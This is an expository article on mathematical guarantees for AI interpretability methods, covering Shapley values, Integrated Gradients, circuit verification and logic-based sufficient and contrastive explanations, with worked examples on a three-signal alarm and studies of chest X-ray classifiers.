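# Mathematical guarantees for interpretability methods and their use in safety-critical systems

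## What interpretability methods produce and what a guarantee would add

Interpretability, which many researchers call explainable AI, is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a trained model gives the outputs it does. It usually studies neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts these parameters until the program fits a set of examples. Nobody writes the program's rules by hand, and reading the parameters one by one does not reveal them. A hospital that buys a network for reading X-rays may know how often it is right without knowing what in the image it responds to. Interpretability methods offer an explanation, but most come with no proof that the explanation is true of the model, which is a serious gap if people want to rely on it to keep a system safe.

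After training, a model is a fixed mathematical function f. Its input x is a list of numbers called input features, such as the brightness of each pixel or a loan applicant's income and debts. Its output f(x) is a number or list of numbers, such as a score for each disease on a checklist. A neural network computes this output in layers, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. An explanation is something simpler, such as a heatmap or a diagram, that a person or program derives from f. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it agrees with what the model does. They test that agreement in many ways, and an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

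### Inputs that matter and parts that compute

Feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to one of the model's outputs. For an image, the numbers form a heatmap, or saliency map, that is brightest where the pixels contributed most. A contribution only makes sense relative to something, so many methods need a baseline, which can be a single reference input, such as a black image, or a distribution of inputs. Some methods, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, satisfy completeness, meaning that the numbers add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.

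Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way. Their positive images came from a public collection of figures in papers and on websites, and their negative images came from a single American hospital. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the laterality markers, the small labels that show which side of the body is which. These markers looked different in the two sources. To check whether the networks relied on them, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19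 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a network's activations to work out which internal parts compute what. The typical result is a circuit, a part of the network's computation graph that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. They typically test it by patching, which means replacing some activations with other values and observing the effect on the output.

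*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the sentence, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of Claude, with 30 million units that often correspond to recognisable concepts. (These units are also called features, but they lie inside the network and are not parts of the input.) By tracing which units drove which, they found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut. Because they found this path in the imitation, it was still only a hypothesis about Claude. They then tested it in Claude itself by replacing the activity that stood for Texas with the activity that stood for California,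 and the output changed to "Sacramento".

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this experiment counts as a test because the researchers had their explanation first and then measured the original model's output, which the explanation did not control. If the path had been wrong, the predicted effect would not have appeared. The test is somewhat weaker because the units the researchers manipulated still belonged to the imitation. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words.

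Both of these cases ended in an experiment that could have contradicted the explanation. Without such a test, a method can produce an explanation even when there is almost nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard statistics of the day, found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The counterpart in AI is a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. In the paper's minimal example, a random version of the language model BERT processes 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of the model's internal values correlate "significantly" with whether the review is positive. A routine correction for testing many hypotheses at once removes that result. In harder cases, the effect is well above chance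 but no larger than a random network would produce. Earlier researchers have also obtained plausible saliency maps and circuits from random networks.

### An alarm with three signals

A much smaller model makes it easier to see what an explanation can and cannot claim. Take an alarm that reads three yes/no signals, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of them 1 (on) or 0 (off), and follows the rule

f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃).

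The alarm sounds for three of the eight possible inputs: (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). Suppose all three signals are on, giving the input (1,1,1), and someone asks why the alarm is sounding.

One attribution method switches off each signal in turn. Switching off x₁ stops the alarm, but switching off only x₂ or only x₃ does not, so the method assigns the three signals 1, 0 and 0. At this input, these numbers satisfy completeness with "everything off" as the baseline, because they add up to f(1,1,1) − f(0,0,0) = 1. But x₂ and x₃ still matter despite their scores of 0, because switching off both together stops the alarm.

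Another approach is to look for a sufficient explanation, a set of features that fixes the output when held at their current values, whatever the other features do. The alarm has two minimal ones at this input, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can alter the output when only those features change. The alarm also has two of these, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. Even for this one-line rule, the explanations are all true but involve different signals, because they are answers to different questions.

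### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a statement or bound that can be proved about an explanation. It includes the claim, the range of inputs the claim covers, the assumptions behind it, and whether it holds always or with a stated probability. A certificate is a checkable bound of this kind attached to an explanation.

For the sufficient explanation {x₁, x₂}, the claim is that the alarm sounds whenever x₁ and x₂ are both on. The claim's range is both values of x₃. The assumptions are that the formula describes the alarm as installed and that every signal is exactly 0 or 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover a failing sensor that sends a value in between. Checking the two values of x₃ proves that the claim always holds within those limits.

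If x₂ is dropped from the explanation, only x₁ is held on, and the alarm sounds in three of the four remaining cases. If x₂ and x₃ are independent and each is on half of the time, the alarm sounds with probability 3/4. This is still a guarantee, but it now depends on an assumption about how the signals behave. If x₂ and x₃ always go on and off together, the probability is 1/2.

A large model has too many possible inputs to list, so probabilistic guarantees often rely on random sampling. If a claim holds on all 300 inputs drawn at random from a source, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of inputs from that source. If the failure rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no failures less than 5% of the time. This guarantee does not cover inputs from another source, such as a different hospital.

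*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses the name formal explainable AI for the study of explanations with provable guarantees. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, supply an instance in which all four parts are visible. They start from the complaint that most methods for finding circuits are heuristic: a circuit may match the network on the inputs that researchers tried and stop matching after a tiny change to one of them. Their remedy is to require, for every input z in a region Z,

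‖f_C(z | C̄ = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ.

Here f_G is the whole network, and f_C is what remains when only the circuit C computes and everything outside it, C̄, stays frozen at values α. The two outputs differ by at most the tolerance δ for every input in Z, which consists of small balls around chosen inputs. A neural network verifier, a program that can prove a property for every input in a region, has checked this. The main assumption is the choice of α. The same circuit might fail with other frozen values, and Hadad and colleagues define a separate guarantee to deal with that.

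Readers are most likely to misunderstand the claim. Šekrst and Geld discuss natural language autoencoders, in which one network turns an activation into a few English phrases and a second network rebuilds the activation from those phrases. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries enough information to identify the activation. It does not show that the text correctly describes what the activation does, though a regulator might well assume that it does.

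*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they cover and the set of explanations that their evidence cannot distinguish. The last item matters because different explanations can fit the same evidence. For example, someone who tested the alarm only with x₁ on could not distinguish its rule from "x₂ OR x₃".

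### A true explanation of a dangerous model

Suppose that x₂ and x₃ come from two gas detectors and x₁ from a switch that is on while a pump is running. The plant needs an alarm that sounds whenever either detector finds gas, but the model above stays silent if the pump is off, even when there is gas. Every explanation of it given above is still provably true, yet someone could be killed because the alarm didn't sound. A guarantee about an explanation shows that the explanation matches the model, but safety also depends on whether the model does what the world requires of it. Conversely, an engineer might prove that a system never leaves its safe limits and have no explanation of how it works.

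The COVID-19 networks are a real example of this. The researchers confirmed by experiment that the networks used the markers, so the explanation was true, but the networks were unfit for use in a hospital. The explanation was valuable because it exposed this fault, and DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical deployment.

Heatmaps have done worse at catching individual mistakes. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital. They examined 303,768 decisions per network, from that hospital and from outside sites in the United States and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false positives, depending on the network and the site. The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap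 concentrated on the chest, as a stand-in for how sensible it looked. By this measure, wrong flags usually looked as sensible as correct ones. Adding the measure to an error detector that used the model's own confidence improved the detector by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and for one network it made the detector worse in Vietnam.

That network's heatmaps were produced by Grad-CAM, which gives them an exact mathematical property. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, the values over the whole image add up to a fixed multiple of the disease score minus a constant. This is true for every X-ray from every hospital, but it doesn't help distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones, because a confident false positive also rests on strong evidence located in the chest. The study used one summary of the heatmaps and no human readers, so radiologists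 may get something from them that the measure missed. The two X-ray studies are still compatible, since saliency maps helped researchers find a fault that affected a whole model but did not help identify the patients whose X-rays a model misread.

### Safety-critical and other high-stakes uses

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites Knight's definition of a safety-critical system as one whose failure could result in loss of life or significant property damage. The most important uses here are those where a failure can injure or kill, such as driving or diagnosis. Safety-critical industries often rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. An explanation with a mathematical guarantee could be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but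 which guarantee would help depends on the harm. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) points out that some misclassifications are far more dangerous than others, and proposes proving how well a decision resists being changed to one specific, high-risk alternative.

Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Systems that serve only convenience or efficiency do not have a safety function. This test depends on the provider's intent rather than on the possible consequences of a failure, which Knight uses.

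Other uses are high-stakes without being safety-critical. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page notes that mistakes there can affect a person's livelihood and fundamental rights, but a refused loan does not injure anyone the way a missed pneumothorax can. The applicant may also want an explanation for a different reason, to learn what to change or contest.

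### Five views and what divides them

Researchers disagree about what kind of guarantee an interpretability method should carry, and five views dominate.

- A method should satisfy axioms, general rules that any fair division of credit among the input features ought to obey.
- An explanation should come with a proof, checked against the model itself, that it holds for every input in a stated range.
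- An explanation should carry a statistical certificate, a bound that holds with a stated probability and that sampling can establish even when the model is large.
- The guarantee should concern the network's internal mechanisms, so that a circuit or a simple algorithm provably matches what the network computes.
- Explanations should not bear the weight at all, and safety should rest on readable models, whose whole decision rule a person can follow, or on tests of behaviour.

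The disputes between them concern five questions. Can a user predict a model's behavior from an attribution that satisfies the axioms? Does a model have one correct explanation, or several that the available evidence cannot distinguish? Can proofs scale to models as large as those companies deploy? Which uses in medicine, transport and credit need a guarantee before anyone relies on the system? Can a developer base a decision to release a general-purpose AI model on interpretability?

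## The case for attribution methods built on axioms

Attributions are hard to test because nobody has the correct scores to compare them with, so researchers rely on indirect checks. They may scramble the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the model's output falls, or draw a box around the object in a photograph and measure how much of the attribution lands inside it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found problems with both. A scrambled image may look unlike anything the network saw in training, which alone can make the output fall. The box check penalises a method for highlighting the background, even if the model uses the background. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that would show whether the altered images, the model or the attribution method was at fault.

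Researchers who take the axiomatic approach first write down axioms and then look for an attribution method that provably satisfies them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that a property proved for a method holds on every dataset, whereas a good score on one benchmark may not carry over to the next. This is an advantage for someone who has to choose a method before knowing which models it will explain.

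### Six properties and the mistakes they rule out

Write φᵢ for the score of feature i at the input x, x′ for the baseline and d for the number of features. With a single baseline input, completeness requires

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′).

Scoring signals by switching them off one at a time violates completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the change in the output, even on very simple rules. For "x₂ OR x₃" with both signals on, switching off either one changes nothing, so both score 0 even though together they turned the output from 0 to 1. For "x₁ AND x₂" with both signals on, each scores 1, so the scores total 2 although the output changed by only 1. Completeness prevents credit from being lost or counted twice, which matters most when the output is a quantity such as an insurance premium.

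The dummy property requires φᵢ = 0 whenever changing feature i never changes f. This prevents a method from attributing a prediction to a feature that the model does not use. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses the applicant's sex needs an attribution method with at least this property.

Symmetry requires equal attributions (φᵢ = φⱼ) for features i and j if swapping them never changes f and they have equal values in both the input (xᵢ = xⱼ) and the baseline (x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ). Without this axiom, a score could depend on which feature comes first in the data file.

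Linearity requires an attribution method φ to satisfy φ(a·f₁ + b·f₂) = a·φ(f₁) + b·φ(f₂) for models f₁ and f₂. If a hospital averages the outputs of two models, the attributions for the combined model are the averages of the separate attributions, so its explanation is consistent with those of the two originals.

Sensitivity requires φᵢ ≠ 0 if x and x′ differ only in feature i and f(x) ≠ f(x′). Scoring a feature by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly, violates this requirement. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. If x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient at x is zero, so the only feature gets no credit for the change in output.

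An attribution method φ is implementation invariant if φ(f₁) = φ(f₂) whenever f₁(x) = f₂(x) for every x. Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that works through a network layer by layer, lacks this property. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider the product of three features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zeros. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The two networks always give the same output, so the scores differ only because of the order in which the networks multiply the features.

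### Shapley's theorem

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a solution to the problem of dividing money that several players earn together. A function v gives the amount v(S) that each group S could earn without the others, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty group. Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing the total satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity. Here the axioms are about v, so a dummy is a player who adds nothing to any group, and two players are symmetric if they always add the same amount.

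The proof starts with the simplest games. Pick a group T and let the game pay 1 if all of T are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never add anything, so the dummy axiom gives them 0. Players inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by completeness each share is 1/|T|, where |T| is the number of players in T. Any game is a weighted sum of these all-or-nothing games in exactly one way. The weight c_T is what T earns beyond the weights of all the smaller groups inside it, and it can be negative. Linearity then leaves no freedom:

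φᵢ = sum of c_T / |T| over all groups T that contain i.

There is another way to compute the same numbers. Let the players enter a room in random order, and give each one the amount by which the group's earnings rise when that player enters. In an all-or-nothing game, the last member of T to arrive collects the whole payment, and each member is equally likely to be last, so each expects 1/|T| again. Counting the orders gives the usual formula, a sum over all groups S that do not contain i:

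φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

### How SHAP turns a model into a game

A model has features instead of players, and someone has to decide what it "earns" when only some features are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X)].

The first term is the average output over inputs that match x on the features in S, and the second is the average over all inputs. For a loan applicant, v({income}) is the average score of people with the same income minus the overall average. Lundberg and Lee called the Shapley values of this game SHAP values. An applicant's SHAP values add up to their score minus the overall average.

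Lundberg and Lee's argument for SHAP uses slightly different axioms. They noticed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature present. They then required completeness, a score of zero for missing features, and consistency, which means that a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every group of other features as before. They claimed that only Shapley values meet all three requirements and that symmetry doesn't have to be assumed separately.

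That last claim is wrong, as Sundararajan and Najmi noticed and van Batenburg (2025) showed in detail in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. A method that always adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it causes meets all three requirements. In the alarm example, if it starts with everything off and adds x₁, x₂ and x₃ in that order, it assigns them 0, 1 and 0, although x₂ and x₃ play identical roles. Van Batenburg proved uniqueness after restoring the symmetry axiom and restricting the axioms to the features present in the input.

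The exact formula requires the value of all 2^d groups, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in a reasonable time. For other models, software can estimate Shapley values from a sample of groups, because Lundberg and Lee showed that the values are also the solution of a weighted regression over all the groups.

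### Integrated Gradients and its path argument

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan wanted a method for networks with thousands of inputs. Integrated Gradients moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to x and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

The function that goes flat at x = 1 has a gradient of 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and a gradient of 0 over the second half. Multiplying the change in input, 2, by the average gradient, 1/2, gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in output.

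Completeness follows from the chain rule. As the input moves along a smooth path γ(α) from x′ to x, the output changes at the rate Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ × dγᵢ/dα. Integrating this sum along the path gives f(x) − f(x′), and the integral of the i-th term is feature i's score. A feature that f ignores has a zero gradient everywhere, so the dummy property also holds. Linearity and implementation invariance hold because the formula uses only derivatives of f. Every smooth path, straight or not, therefore gives an attribution with these properties, so choosing one path requires a further criterion.

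The 2017 paper also claimed that only path methods satisfy these axioms and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the first claim is false as stated. It relied on a cost-sharing theorem in which costs never fall when someone demands more, but a network's output can fall when a feature rises. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the output never falls as the features move from baseline to input. Other researchers had meanwhile found other paths that preserve symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, singled out the straight line by also requiring that scores not depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. Integrated Gradients now has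 sound uniqueness theorems, but they need more axioms than the 2017 paper claimed.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can still disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the feature that limits the output, while Shapley values give 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan admitted that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. The difference in computation is clearer, since Integrated Gradients needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, even for an image with 10,000 pixels.

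Completeness also gives users an easy way to check the calculation. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and if the scores don't add up to the change in output, the approximation needs more steps. The method has also helped researchers find a design flaw in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours, because the design made the network treat such atoms alike.

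### The alarm under three baselines

The alarm sounds when x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) is true, and all three signals are on. To get its Shapley values, someone must first choose what an absent signal does. It could be on or off at random, each with probability 1/2, or it could simply be off. The average output for each group of signals is then:

| Signals kept on | Absent signals random | Absent signals off |
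|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 0 |
| x₁ | 3/4 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/2 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

With three players, a signal enters first in 1/3 of the orders, after one particular other signal in 1/6, and last in 1/3. For random absent signals this gives

φ₁ = 1/3 (3/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 (1 − 1/2) + 1/6 (1 − 1/2) + 1/3 (1 − 1/2) = 11/24,

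φ₂ = 1/3 (1/2 − 3/8) + 1/6 (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/3 (1 − 1) = 1/12.

By symmetry φ₃ is also 1/12. The total is 5/8, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 3/8.

When absent signals are treated as off, the attributions are quicker to calculate using the weights from Shapley's proof. Only three groups have nonzero weights: {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} have 1 each, and all three signals together have −1, which corrects for counting the same alarm twice. Dividing each weight equally among the signals in its group gives φ₁ = 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 and φ₂ = φ₃ = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The total is now 1.

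Integrated Gradients needs a function that is also defined between on and off. The natural choice is the multilinear extension, f = x₁(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃), which is the probability that the alarm sounds if each signal is independently on with probability xᵢ. Along the straight line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) every signal equals α, so

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ (2α − α²) dα = 2/3 and φ₂ = φ₃ = ∫₀¹ (α − α²) dα = 1/6.

These match the Shapley values because, for a product of |T| signals, the integral gives each signal 1/|T|, as Shapley's rule does. The match depends on how the alarm's function is extended to values between 0 and 1. A network that computed x₁²(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃) would agree with the alarm on all eight possible inputs, but Integrated Gradients would give the three signals scores of 5/6, 1/12 and 1/12. The scores therefore depend partly on the network's behaviour at values that no actual signal takes.

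A third baseline changes the scores far more. As before, x₁ is on while a pump is running, and x₂ and x₃ are gas detectors. If the baseline is "pump running, no gas", or (1,0,0), both methods give 0, 1/2 and 1/2, so x₁, which had most of the credit, now gets none. These scores also satisfy the axioms. They explain why the alarm is sounding now when it was silent a minute ago with the pump running, which may be what the operator wants to know.

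The axioms don't specify the baseline, and defenders of these methods can reasonably call that useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender explaining a refusal could use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that only things the applicant can change receive credit. Choosing a baseline is harder for images. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend one with a near-zero score and no signal, but a black image and an image of random noise both qualify. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores exactly 0 because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, even when those pixels form the object the network is recognising, such as a blackbird.

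### Marginal or conditional

When the baseline is a population, we must also choose how to fill in the absent features. A conditional value function draws them from cases that match the present features, while a marginal value function draws them from the whole population. The two agree if the features are independent, as the alarm's random signals were. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but calculated the marginal one, assuming that features are independent.

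Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal approximation was right and the conditional definition was wrong. In their example, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both equal 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. At the input (1,1), the marginal scores are 1/2 and 0. The conditional scores are 1/4 and 1/4, so half of the credit goes to a feature the model doesn't use. This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, so x₂ is not a dummy in the game, although it is one in the model, which is what an auditor cares about.

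Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model did not use seven of its ten features, but conditional scores computed from the training data were still nonzero for those features. Real data are also sparse, and if none of a patient's values occurs anywhere else in the data, the patient is the only matching case and every feature gets the same score.

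Marginal values can mix features that don't belong together, such as a 22-year-old applicant's age and someone else's 30 years of employment. A model's output for that combination may mean very little. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites the argument that marginal values can therefore mislead when features are highly correlated, and proposes a third kind, in which changing one feature also changes the features it causes.

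Practice is divided between the conditional and marginal versions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to the marginal one and considers the choice unsettled. The marginal version is better suited to auditing what a model uses, because it always gives a score of zero to a feature that the model ignores. The conditional version is useful for learning what a feature's value reveals about the likely output in a given population.

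Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that which feature ranks first and whether a score is positive or negative can depend on whether the output being explained is the model's probability, its log-odds (the same probability on another scale) or its accept/reject decision.

The uniqueness result therefore holds only once someone has fixed the game. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, observe that the axioms govern only how a method combines the values of the groups, which cannot correct a badly chosen value function. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the many possible games make the uniqueness result meaningless. That goes a little too far, because two analysts who agree on the game must still get the same scores, so if their scores differ, they can look for the choice they made differently. But a SHAP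 chart presented without its baseline, value function and output scale lacks most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

### What else a trustworthy method would need

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are widely used in high-stakes work. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis. However, it also proves that such scores can be no better than guessing for some questions about a model's behaviour.

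One difficulty is that the axioms constrain the scores more than they constrain what a reader may infer from them. They give unused features a score of zero, but a feature that matters can also score zero because, as *Null importance* (2026) explains, its contributions to different groups can cancel. This happens with a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two signals is on. When both are on and the baseline is all off, each signal adds 1 if it enters first and subtracts 1 if it enters second, so both score 0 even though switching off either one would change the output.

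The scores also don't show which features are enough to fix a prediction. A simple points system, 2/3·x₁ + 1/6·x₂ + 1/6·x₃, has the same scores as the alarm: 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Keeping x₁ and x₂ on guarantees the alarm's output, but the points total still depends on x₃.

The classical axioms also don't require scores to stay similar when the input changes slightly. Lundstrom and colleagues identified a common class of functions for which Integrated Gradients has no fixed limit on how fast its scores can change. Attackers can exploit such weaknesses to alter an explanation while barely changing the prediction. Retraining the model can change the scores as well. Exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes, so no known method computes them efficiently for every model.

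| Property | What it requires | Mistake it rules out | In the classical axioms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output | Losing credit or counting it twice | Yes |
| Dummy | A feature the model ignores scores 0 | Blaming an unused feature | Yes |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values score the same | Favouring a feature for its place in the list | Yes |
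| Linearity | Scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores | Explaining a combined model in a way that contradicts its parts | Yes |
| Sensitivity | If one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature's score is not 0 | Missing a feature because the output has gone flat | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Models with identical outputs get identical scores | Reporting the wiring as if it were behaviour | Yes |
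| Faithfulness | The scores agree with the model's behaviour on a stated test | Trusting a plausible but false account | Not mentioned |
| Input stability | Small changes to the input do not overturn the explanation | Relying on an accident of one input | Not mentioned |
| Retraining stability | Training again with another random seed gives the same explanation | Mistaking a chance result of training for a lasting pattern | Not mentioned |
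| Sufficiency | The features singled out fix the prediction, whatever the others do within a stated range | Leaving out a feature that could change the prediction | Not mentioned |
| Computability | Software can find the scores, or a bound on their error, in the time available | Treating a rough estimate as the exact value | Not mentioned |

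## The case for explanations proved against the model

Formal explainable AI starts from the question of which features are enough to fix a prediction, which the axioms for attribution do not settle. Researchers in this field, including Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan, want explanations for high-risk uses to follow logically from the model. A computer can then check an explanation against the model, and one exception refutes it. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) argues that most explanation methods lack this rigour, so using them in safety-critical work creates distrust.

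*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which a model diagnoses skin diseases. An explanation lists only the patient's lesions, such as plaques and ulcers, but patients with similar lesions and different skin tones receive different diagnoses. The explanation is false and hides a bias. Nobody could prove it against the model, because a proof would have to cover patients of every skin tone.

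### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

The sufficient and contrastive explanations of the alarm have exact logical definitions that apply to any model. Let x be the input and f(x) the class that the model assigns to it. A set of features S is sufficient if

∀z [ (zᵢ = xᵢ for all i ∈ S) → f(z) = f(x) ].

Here ∀z means "for every input z". If dropping any feature from S would break this, S is minimal, and researchers call it an abductive explanation. A set Y can change the prediction if

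∃z [ (zᵢ = xᵢ for all i ∉ Y) ∧ f(z) ≠ f(x) ],

where ∃z means "for at least one input z". A minimal set of this kind is a contrastive explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, describe abductive explanations as answers to "Why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "Why not?". For a model that outputs a number, the condition f(z) = f(x) becomes |f(z) − f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest change that a user considers harmless.

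These definitions let the free features take any value in their range. A local version adds the condition ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, so only inputs within ε of x count. Huang and Marques-Silva use a model that outputs 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, with the input (1,1,1). If the features can be any real numbers, only the full set of three is sufficient, because a large enough change to any one of them alters the output. If the changes to the three features can total at most 1, then x₁ alone is sufficient. With x₁ held at 1, x₂ + x₃ can reach at most 3, and the output changes only when that sum exceeds 4.

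### Remove and verify

The standard algorithm starts with every feature held at its value and tries to free them one at a time. At each step it asks whether any setting of the free features could change the prediction. If so, the feature stays in the explanation, and otherwise it goes. For the alarm, f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), with all three signals on, the run looks like this:

| Signal tested | Signals still held on | Can the alarm fall silent? | Result |
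|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ and x₃ | Yes, at (0,1,1) | x₁ stays |
| x₂ | x₁ and x₃ | No | x₂ goes |
| x₃ | x₁ | Yes, at (1,0,0) | x₃ stays |

The result is {x₁, x₃}. One pass is enough to make it minimal, even though the algorithm tested x₁ before it freed x₂. Freeing more features only adds possible inputs, so the counterexample (0,1,1) still applies at the end, and x₁ is still necessary.

If the algorithm tests x₃ before x₂, it frees x₃ and returns {x₁, x₂}, which is equally valid. The user or the software chooses the order, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either result.

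The counterexamples also give both contrastive explanations, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, because (0,1,1) differs from (1,1,1) only in x₁, and (1,0,0) differs from it in x₂ and x₃.

### How the two kinds of explanation fit together

A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them. A set that hits both {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} needs x₁ and either x₂ or x₃, so the minimal ones are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, the alarm's two abductive explanations. In the other direction, the minimal sets that hit both of these are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, the contrastive explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this two-way relationship holds for every model and every prediction, building on Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems.

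A sufficient set must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, all the features in some contrastive explanation would be free, and changing them could alter the prediction, which contradicts sufficiency. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation is sufficient, because the features left free do not include a whole contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot alter the prediction.

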